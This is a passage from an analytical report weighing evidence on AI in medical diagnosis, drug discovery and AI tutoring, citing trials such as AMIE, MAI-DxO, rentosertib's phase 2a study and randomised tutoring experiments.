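The set of journal cases also contains no healthy patients and nobody with a trivial complaint. A system that always suspected something rare could do well on it but raise too many false alarms in a clinic. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain rare disease, and a system detects 83% of those who have it but also suspects it in 5% of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients it would raise about 51 alarms, and on average fewer than one would be correct. The 5% is made up, because nobody can measure a false-alarm rate on cases where everyone is seriously ill.

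Microsoft also did not measure whether any patient got better. The cases were written records, and it is easier to get information from a gatekeeper that answers precisely in medical language than from a frightened person who forgets to mention a symptom. The study does show that a language model can gather evidence in a sensible order and draw on more medical knowledge than one generalist can remember. That does not meet this report's definition of superhuman in one domain, because the best experts took no part in the study.

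In November 2025, Suleyman expected medical superintelligence "in the next few years", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft to develop healthcare AI ‘superintelligence’*. He described it there as "expert-level performance" across diagnostics, which is a lower bar than beating the best experts. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports that he now expects major deployments in 2027.

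Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will receive their usual care, and those who consent will also interact with the system so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The system will therefore get its information from real people instead of the gatekeeper. The study can't show whether the system improves anyone's health, because the patients' treatment won't depend on its recommendations.

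### From records to patients

Researchers at the same hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested a model on real emergency records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that they graded its diagnoses at three points, from first assessment to admission. At the first, when the least information is available, a preview of OpenAI's o1 gave the exact diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of cases. Two experienced doctors did so in 55.3% and 50%, according to Reason. The doctors who graded the answers did not know which came from the model. However, the patients had already been treated, and the model only had to read what hospital staff had chosen to record.

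Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) had to question patients itself. Between April and November 2025, adults who had booked a visit to a primary care clinic at Beth Israel for a new, urgent but non-emergency complaint chatted with it in writing from home, up to five days before the visit. AMIE took a history, suggested possible diagnoses and prepared a summary for the doctor. *The Lancet* published the results in October 2026. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that 114 people enrolled and 98 completed both the chat and the visit.

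The eventual diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases, among the top three in 75% and among the top seven in 90%. Much of the press coverage used the 90% figure, which is appropriate for a tool that reminds a doctor of possibilities, but the 56% figure is more relevant for a system that has to choose a treatment by itself.

The gap between AMIE and the clinic's own doctors was smaller than the gap between AI and doctors in Microsoft's comparison. The preprint *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that reviewers who did not know whose work they were reading rated the lists of diagnoses and the treatment plans as similar in overall quality. The doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE had no access to medical records and could not examine anyone, so its job was somewhat different from the doctors'.

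A doctor watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the supervisors noted one hallucination, a statement with no basis, and stepped in with clinical clarifications in five cases. The absence of emergency stops in 98 conversations is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. By a standard rule of thumb, something that has not happened in *n* attempts could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*. Here that is 3%, or one dangerous conversation in 33, which a busy health service could not accept. The clinic had also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and psychiatric complaints.

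Doctors read AMIE's report before 44 of the visits. They said it helped them prepare for 33 and could have changed their approach in 25. The study had no comparison group of patients, so it can't show whether those changes did any good.

Penda Health and OpenAI ran a larger study at 15 of Penda's primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult, which worked in the background and interrupted only when it found a likely mistake in the clinician's notes or decisions. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

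That is better evidence of usefulness than a simulation, because the clinicians were treating real patients and the tool could change what they did. Fewer errors were recorded, but there was no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a real benefit would be hard to detect.

### When patients ask the chatbot themselves

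In all of these studies, a professional stood between the model and the treatment, but many people now consult a chatbot without one. Infobae reports that Microsoft alone receives 50 million health questions a day through its Copilot assistant and its search engine.

Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read a medical scenario written by doctors, then had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned participants to use either one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use.

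When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the comparison group. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time, and their users less than 44.2%. The transcripts show that people left out important details and that models mixed good suggestions with bad ones, which users could not tell apart.

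The participants were acting out an illness, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, as AMIE does by design. But the 60-point gap between a model's score and its users' scores is far larger than the gain from Microsoft's panel. A more capable model would not necessarily close that gap, because it would still have to ask about details the patient leaves out, such as a headache having come on suddenly.

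### Would doctors get in the way?

In September 2026 Emanuel and Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone will outperform a doctor and AI working together. The opposite might be expected, because even if ordinary people lose most of a model's skill when they use it, doctors could preserve that skill and add their own.

A doctor who uses a diagnostic system can end up less accurate than the system alone by rejecting its correct answers. Suppose the system is right in 85 cases out of 100, and the doctor overrules it in 20. If the system was wrong in eight of those and the doctor corrects all eight, but it was right in the other 12, the pair ends up with 81 correct. The doctor improves on the system only if most of the answers they overrule are wrong, and that gets harder as the system's mistakes become rarer.

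Several experiments fit this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), a randomised trial with 50 physicians, doctors scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff et al., 2025) tested an early relative of AMIE on journal cases like Microsoft's. The model's list of ten possible diagnoses contained the right answer 59.1% of the time, compared with 51.7% for doctors who used the model.

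The same doctors scored 44.4% with ordinary search, so the model helped them, though they scored lower with it than it did alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better of the two partners alone. Pairing tended to improve on the better partner's results when that partner was the human and to worsen them when it was the AI.

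But all of these experiments used tasks that a machine could attempt alone. A written case already includes the examination results, which somebody had to get by feeling the abdomen and noticing that the patient was confused. It also matters how doctors and software share the work. In a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, software sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas, and radiologists made the decisions. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common than when two radiologists read each scan, as is usual (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000 women), and the radiologists had far fewer scans to read.

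The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of American doctors, disagrees. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to convey that AI should assist physicians, not replace them. The association has an obvious professional interest in that conclusion, but it is right that most of the evidence for AI alone comes from written cases. The experiments support Emanuel and Khosla's claim on the narrow task of diagnosing a disease from a file, but the claim is still a forecast when applied to the care of a patient from first complaint to recovery.

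### Losing the skill to disagree

A doctor who supervises a machine has to be able to tell when it is wrong, but people lose skills they stop using. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced software that highlights polyps on the screen. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, when doctors were using the software for some patients, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it.

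Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a six-point drop within months is worrying. The study was not a randomised trial, and a change in workload or in the mix of patients could account for some of the drop. It also covers a visual skill, and nobody knows whether reasoning about symptoms fades as quickly. Trainees could qualify without ever having learned to do the work unaided.

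Both camps can cite doctors' loss of skill. It is a reason to make doctors practise without AI, which the medical association's view of their role seems to require. But if hospitals neglect this practice, the doctor's signature becomes a formality, and Emanuel and Khosla's prediction comes true partly because doctors have become less skilled.

### Access, cost and who may decide

The largest benefits would probably go to people who now see no doctor. Even a system only as good as a decent generalist would help a patient who lives two days' travel from a specialist, so whether it beats the best experts hardly matters there. The model that Microsoft is building with Mayo Clinic, one of America's best-known hospital groups, will start inside Mayo, whose patients have the least need of it. Mayo is still a sensible place to test the model, since it has plenty of experts to catch mistakes.

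Cheaper advice doesn't guarantee cheaper medicine. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the tests MAI-DxO chose cost a third to a half as much as those the doctors chose, but these figures are estimates from list prices, not savings in a hospital. Strong models used on their own can order more expensive testing than doctors do. In the 2025 version, o3 ordered $7,850 of tests per case, compared with $2,963 for the doctors. If a consultation costs almost nothing, people will also have more of them, and some will lead to scans and biopsies that nobody would otherwise have ordered.

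The most likely early change for doctors is that they will spend less time taking histories and listing possible diagnoses, which AMIE already does reasonably well. They would still examine patients, operate, persuade people to take unpleasant drugs for years, and bear responsibility when things go wrong.

When a doctor makes the final decision with advice from an AI system, a patient who sues will usually sue the doctor, even if the error began with the software. Doctors therefore have a reason to overrule the system whenever its advice would be hard to defend in court, even when it is right. If the system decides alone, there is no doctor to sue, so either the developer or the clinic that installed it has to accept the risk and find an insurer.

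American states have begun to decide whether medical AI may act alone, and they disagree. Reason reports that Nevada bars AI systems from providing professional mental health care, and that Illinois bars them from providing therapy and bars therapists from using them to make independent therapeutic decisions. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state allowed it and the Food and Drug Administration had authorised the system.

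In January 2026, without waiting for Congress, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs with no doctor involved. The list excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse and drugs for attention disorders, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers the system's decisions. The medical association's chief executive warned that AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients. But the system's task is much smaller than the one Microsoft tested, because a human doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug.

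## New medicines: the forecast of a century's progress in a decade

A better diagnosis helps only if a treatment exists, and for many diseases there is no good one. In his 2024 essay, Amodei forecast that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into the first 5 to 10 years after it exists. He thinks doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more, and the human lifespan could double to about 150 years. He calls these guesses and expects many of the details to be wrong.

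### Where the factor of ten comes from

Amodei starts by claiming that more than half of the progress in biology has come from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR.

He then argues that a shortage of talent limits how often such discoveries happen. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have been made years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Others began as small projects that few people thought promising, so a lack of money was not the main obstacle.

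His last premise is that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many AI researchers could pursue them at the same time. He guesses the discoveries would come at least ten times as often. He doubts a hundredfold increase is possible, because some experiments have to follow others and new instruments take time to build.

Repeated success is weaker evidence of talent than it looks, because someone who has made one discovery finds it easier to get money, equipment and good students. Missing data also held CRISPR back. Biologists learned only in 2005 that many of the sequences between its repeats matched viral DNA. Finding those matches required databases of viral DNA that even a cleverer biologist would not have had in 1990.

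The conclusion also depends on how the discoveries combine with the other sources of progress. Suppose discoveries account for half of all progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old rate. If the contributions of the two halves add together, biology moves 5.5 times as fast and makes 55 years of progress in ten, which is within Amodei's range. If every discovery must instead pass through the slow half before it helps anyone, the bottleneck formula applies, and ten years bring only about 18 years of progress.

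The history of genome sequencing suggests that the slow half matters a great deal. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, notes that the price of sequencing a human genome fell more than 100,000-fold, from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 24 new drugs in 2001 and roughly twice as many, 50, in 2021.

### One drug, from idea to approval

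Rentosertib is Insilico Medicine's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. About 5 million people have the disease, and they live for an average of three to four years after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, an article from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose doctors led the drug's main trial.

AI systems proposed both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a molecule for further testing. Insilico says this stage usually takes two and a half to four years, so AI may have saved one to two and a half years.

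The drug then had to go through human trials, which normally have three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises them from FDA figures.

| Phase | People | Main question | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
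| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Rentosertib entered phase 1 in early 2022, with 78 healthy volunteers. Phase 3 began in September 2026, and the main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. On that schedule, human testing will take nearly eight years, after a discovery stage of 18 months.

For example, if a drug takes 12 years to develop and four of those years precede human trials, doing that early work ten times faster would shorten the total to 8.4 years, and even instant discovery would leave eight years.

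But only part of those eight years is spent waiting for the drug to act. In phase 3, each patient will take rentosertib or a placebo for one year, but the trial is due to last about three years. It needs roughly 320 patients from 47 Chinese centres, or about seven per centre, so finding them will presumably take much of that time. Another 15 months passed between the publication of the phase 2 results and the first phase 3 patient.

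AI could shorten these delays by searching hospital records for suitable patients, writing the trial plan and preparing the paperwork. If it halved the eight years, the 12-year drug would take 4.4 years. Patients would still have to volunteer, and someone would have to examine them.

### What AI-designed drugs have shown so far

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, tested rentosertib in a 12-week phase 2a trial (a small, early version of phase 2) of 71 patients. They randomly assigned 18 patients to 30 mg once a day, 18 to 30 mg twice a day, 18 to 60 mg once a day and 17 to a placebo. The patients also stayed on their standard medicines, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

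The trial mainly tested safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients in the three drug groups had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% of those on placebo. Those who stopped treatment because of side effects mostly had liver problems or diarrhoea.

The change in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, attracted attention. Capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 ml (95% confidence interval −116.1 to 75.6) in the placebo group.

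An improvement is encouraging in a disease where lung function normally only declines. However, the difference between the two groups is about 119 ml, and a rough calculation from the two intervals puts the margin of error at about 130 ml either way. Chance could therefore explain the difference, especially as this was the best of three doses. If phase 3 has equal-sized groups and the measurements vary as much as before, the margin would shrink to about 43 ml, small enough to confirm an effect of this size.

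No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked, on 18 November 2026. The closest candidate was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the drug company Takeda acquired from Nimbus Therapeutics. Nimbus used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but the drug's target was already known. Its head of research said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020.

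If zasocitinib doesn't count as an AI drug, the most advanced candidates are in phase 3. They include rentosertib and GB-0895, an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines says it "optimized using AI". GB-0895's two trials, of 786 people each, should report in late 2028 or early 2029. Other candidates have failed, including one in phase 1 and one in phase 2a. Rentosertib is the clearest test of what AI can contribute, because AI both found its target and designed its molecule.

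### More successes or shorter trials

Most drugs that enter human trials are never approved. Multiplying the FDA's pass rates for the three phases gives a 6% to 7% chance of getting through all of them, though the overall success rate is often given as about 10%. If AI raised that from 10% to 30%, the same number of trials would produce three times as many medicines, although no trial would be any shorter. Reaching 30% would require each phase to pass about two-thirds of its drugs, which phase 1 already does.

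The improvement would therefore have to come in phases 2 and 3, where drugs fail mostly because they don't work well enough. Early evidence doesn't show much improvement there. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, a higher rate than usual. About 40% passed phase 2, close to the historical average, though the sample was small. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules that people can tolerate, but not yet at choosing the right biological targets for them.

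Trial length also affects how many medicines arrive within a decade. If each drug takes 8.4 years, only those started in the first 1.6 years can reach patients in time. If each takes 4.4 years, companies have 5.6 years to start them, so three and a half times as many could arrive. Amodei's forecast of 5 to 10 years therefore depends on short trials as well as good drugs.

Amodei thinks good drugs would need only short trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and it takes a huge study to distinguish that from chance. His argument is statistically sound, since detecting an effect twice as large takes only about a quarter as many patients. He points out that the mRNA vaccines against Covid were approved in nine months, and assumes that a drug that works very well would take about a year from start to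 finish.

Zasocitinib is a useful check on this argument because its effect is very large. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports that about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. In one of the two phase 3 trials, the drug was measurably better than the placebo by week 4. Yet the trials enrolled 1,801 patients in total and lasted 52 and 60 weeks.

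People take a psoriasis pill for years, so their doctors need to know whether the benefit lasts and what harm builds up. Detecting rare side effects also requires testing a drug on many patients, however well it works. If none of 1,000 patients has a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Amodei's argument is therefore strongest for fatal diseases, where patients will accept more risk, and weaker for pills that millions of fairly healthy people would take for decades.

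### The disputed enzyme

Most of the progress Amodei forecasts would come from new tools like CRISPR, and in September 2026 his company, Anthropic, announced a candidate for such a tool. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude, working "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The agents were looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the company's technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a survey of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed a repeating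 pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme, which belongs to a family found in very large viruses that infect bacteria.

Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. If all the agents ran throughout, they used about 20,000 agent-hours, or roughly ten working years for one person. The parallel search probably took more hours of work than a good scientist would have needed, but it finished much sooner. Amodei's argument relies on this kind of gain in speed.

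Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively in that research, and the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its results with the model. Claude may therefore have learned of the finding from his team. The overlap alone doesn't prove that, because two groups searching similar databases could find the same enzymes independently. But if Mestre is right about the overlap, his team had already made the discovery, and Claude's contribution was at most to announce it sooner.

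Anthropic's researchers don't yet know what the repeats do, and no peer-reviewed journal had published the work when Scripps News reported on it. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, said the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing.

By Amodei's account, biologists knew about CRISPR for about 25 years before they used it. The new enzyme is at the start of that process, and how long it takes to find out what it does will be a better test of his forecast than the 21-hour search. Anthropic also has a financial interest in what the enzyme turns out to do. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the prospectus for the company's share sale, which mentions the discovery as a possible gene-editing tool and says AI could cure cancer, Alzheimer's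 and heart disease.

### Slow experiments and missing data

McCarty shares Amodei's hopes but thinks biology isn't ready for such powerful AI. Biologists often can't predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein inside a bacterium until they try it. Inserting DNA into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day, and Alzheimer's disease develops over decades.

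Laboratory experiments also fail for reasons that are hard to detect from a computer. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. Rodriques's laboratory spent six months finding out that a project was failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. A robot that only moves liquids would have kept repeating the failed experiment.

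Amodei answers the complaint about data by saying that powerful AI would run its own experiments and invent better instruments, as well as analyse what others have collected. That is a good answer to the shortage of data, but cells would still take a week to grow. McCarty suggests switching to a faster-growing organism. The usual laboratory bacterium divides every 20 minutes, while one from a salt marsh in Georgia takes 9.4 minutes. This would save a day in some experiments, but it would not speed up the division of human cells.

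Simulation would save more time. If a computer model could predict how a cell responds to a drug, researchers could run most of their experiments in software, where AI already does well. More than a hundred scientists are working on such a virtual cell, but McCarty argues that they first need far better measurements of real cells, which require slow experiments.

Better biomarkers could shorten trials. A biomarker is a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about, as lung capacity is used in place of survival in the rentosertib trial. Biomarkers matter most for ageing, because a trial that waited to see who lived to 150 would not finish in the researchers' lifetimes. But a drug can improve the measurement without helping the patient. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a randomised trial found that the drugs increased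 deaths. Researchers find out whether a biomarker is reliable by running trials long enough to measure the real outcome, so the first trials in a new area would still be slow.

Adaptive trials also save time by changing according to preset rules as results come in, for example by dropping a treatment that isn't working. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested several Covid treatments at once in 2020 and showed within about 100 days that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saved lives. It was that fast because it had thousands of hospital patients and could count deaths after 28 days. An equally well-designed Alzheimer's trial would still take longer, because researchers would have to wait for patients' memories to decline.

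Some critics think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, the LessWrong discussion, objects that he imagines AI systems staying only slightly smarter than the best humans for the whole 5 to 10 years, when they might become far smarter. In a footnote to the essay, Amodei expects AI to improve itself but thinks the effect will be modest, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. For drugs, he is probably right about diminishing returns. A much smarter system might need fewer trials, but each would still have to last long enough to reveal what the drug does.

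### What regulators have changed

American rules have loosened somewhat, though mostly for the stages before and after human trials. In December 2022, Congress removed the legal requirement to test drugs on animals before people. In April 2025, the FDA published a plan to replace much of the animal testing of antibody drugs with computer models and lab-grown human tissue. Two months later, it announced vouchers that promise some companies a review in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. Zasocitinib is on an older fast track. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the drug's review began in September 2026, with a decision due in mid-March 2027.

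The change that affects trials most directly came in February 2026, when the FDA's leaders said that one large trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough for approval. The agency had traditionally expected two. Requiring only one trial reduces the cost and the number of volunteers, but it may save little time, because companies often run the two trials in parallel.

Going further would require regulators to trust an AI system's prediction that a drug is safe. They could reasonably do so if its earlier predictions had matched the results of many full trials, but those trials would have to come first. Regulators also have personal reasons for caution, because the public blames officials who approve a harmful drug but rarely hears about patients who died waiting for a good one. The first medicines from a superintelligent system would therefore probably go through something close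 to the present approval process, and later ones might go through a shorter one.

### The same knowledge and biological weapons

Knowledge of how to treat a disease can also help someone cause one. Anthropic's prospectus, as Turner quotes it, lists the design of biological weapons among the ways people could misuse AI. Someone making such a weapon would not need anyone's permission, so they would avoid some of the delays that slow new medicines.

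Practical laboratory skill is still an obstacle. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of practical biology tasks. Some could use AI models and the others only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference easily explained by chance. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, but chance could explain those differences too.

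This result is reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and models have improved a great deal since. The trial also included no trained biologists, who already have the practical skills the beginners lacked and might gain more from a model's advice.

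## Education: what trials of AI tutors have found

Rich families have long hired private tutors, and the main hope for AI in education is that every child could have one. A tutor that runs on a phone can repeat an explanation forty times and is available the night before the exam. Supporters of the idea often cite a 1984 paper by the American educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who claimed that pupils with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations (two sigma) higher than pupils in an ordinary class. According to Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, Sal Khan, the founder of the teaching site Khan Academy, promoted his AI tutor in 2023 with a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution".

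### Bloom's claim and the smaller effects found since

A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of pupils score within one standard deviation of the average. A gain of two standard deviations would lift a pupil from the middle of the class to above 98% of the pupils without a tutor.

Bloom got his result by combining tutoring with mastery learning, in which pupils must prove that they have learned one topic before they start the next, as Patrinos, Dinarte and colleagues explain in *Can Tutoring—and Technology—Finally Solve Bloom’s Two Sigma Problem?*. Mastery learning accounts for about one of the two standard deviations, according to *Bloom's 2 sigma problem*. No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading* adds that the pupils studied narrow topics, cartography and probability, and took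 tests closely linked to the lessons. A short course can greatly raise a child's score on a test about maps, but it will barely change their score in reading or general mathematics.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) pools 14 trials in which students learned with or without AI and then took a test without it. The average gain from AI was 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29).

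| Source of the gain | Standard deviations | Where a pupil at the 50th percentile ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 747 randomised trials in education | 0.10 | 54th |
| AI, average of 14 trials | 0.19 | 58th |
| Structured human tutoring programmes | 0.29 | 61st |
| Bloom, mastery learning in a class | 1 | 84th |
| Bloom, mastery learning with a tutor | 2 | 98th |

The last column is calculated assuming a bell curve. AI does quite well by the standards of educational research, where most interventions achieve very little. Both AI and human tutors fall far short of Bloom's figure.

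### Four early trials

Results vary widely around the average. In one of the most encouraging trials, Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 Harvard physics students take one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in class, over two weeks. The students learned more from the AI tutor in less time, although the class used active learning, which usually works better than a lecture. But the students were highly motivated, their teachers had carefully designed the tutor, and the researchers tested them straight after each lesson.

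Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran 90-minute mathematics sessions with about 1,000 pupils in a Turkish secondary school. Some practised with plain GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints written by teachers and withheld the answers, and some without AI. All then sat an exam without help. Compared with practising without AI, plain GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% but made no detectable difference to exam scores.

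In Nigeria, a World Bank team led by De Simone (2025) tested six weeks of after-school English practice with Microsoft's Copilot, guided by teachers. Among 759 pupils, those in the programme gained 0.24 standard deviations on an English test and 0.21 on the school's regular exam. The comparison group had no after-school sessions, so the extra hours of English may explain part of the gain.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools in May and June 2025. When pupils got a mathematics question wrong on Eedi's teaching platform, they received a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with Google's LearnLM model. A human tutor checked every message from LearnLM before the pupil saw it.

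In the trial, 65.4% of pupils corrected their mistake after a hint, compared with 91.2% after a human tutor's help and 93.0% after LearnLM's. Pupils who had used LearnLM then got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those who had a human tutor. The interval for that difference runs from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points, so LearnLM's lead could be due to chance. The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages after changing at most a couple of characters, and later found five factual errors among 3,617 drafts. The trial doesn't show how LearnLM would have performed without the tutors' checks.

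### Larger trials in 2026

In Google's next trial, no tutor checked the messages. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classes were meant to spend two of their four weekly lessons working in pairs with Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini that mostly asks questions. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than the other classes' scores (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). The AI lessons replaced ordinary ones, so extra teaching time probably can't explain the gain. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and ran the exams.

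*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports on 7,200 students followed for three terms, from spring 2025 to spring 2026. The researchers asked lecturers to design AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Some lecturers built simulated clients for students to interview, and others built tutors that explained a problem only after students had attempted it. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools at once or a term later. On exams without AI, mostly on paper and under supervision, the tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations per student, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.59.

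Li and colleagues think their results were better than earlier ones because teachers designed the tools themselves instead of having them imposed. That may be right, but no class in the trial used a centrally designed tool for comparison. The pupils in Sierra Leone gained about as much with a single commercial product, although their teachers planned the lessons around it.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Handshake AI, provides the most direct comparison with human tutors. It gave 2,383 people, mostly students aged 18 to 23, an hour of preparation for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. Some typed to one of 13 AI tutors, some had a video call with a human expert, and the rest watched unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by about six percentage points more than the videos did, or one and a half to two extra correct answers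 out of 27. The average gain across the AI tutors was 0.6 percentage points smaller than the gain with human tutors, a difference small enough to count as equivalent under the study's rules. The study also found equivalence on the mathematics questions alone, but could not establish it on the verbal ones.

These are among the better studies in a poor field. *the 50 percent problem*, a critical essay on AI in schools, cites a Stanford review of more than 800 studies that found only 20 whose methods could establish cause and effect. Mind Matters reports that a widely read synthesis of ChatGPT studies was retracted, and one critic said it had combined findings that could not be compared. Most trials are also short. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a synthesis of 44 studies of learning results and finds that 31 lasted eight weeks or less.

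### When pupils choose how to use it

Outside trials, pupils use whatever chatbot is on their phone rather than a carefully designed tutor, usually to get through homework. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 in one Chinese county over 30 months, as the share using AI rose from almost nothing to about 80%. It compared how pupils' results changed after they started using AI with the results of pupils who never did.

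After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and university fell by 24% and 18%, though the full loss took about two years to appear, so an eight-week trial would miss most of it.

A loss of 20% here equals 1.4 standard deviations, enough to take a pupil from the middle of the year group to about the 8th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues explain that the effect looks so large partly because averaging a pupil's marks over seven to nine subjects narrows the spread between pupils. They say the loss is about half as large when measured against the spread in a single subject. That would still be one of the largest effects in educational research.

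The study was not an experiment, and it relied on pupils to report when they started using AI. Losing interest in school may lead a teenager both to start copying homework from a chatbot and to do worse in exams. Some of the loss could therefore have happened without AI, though probably not all of it.

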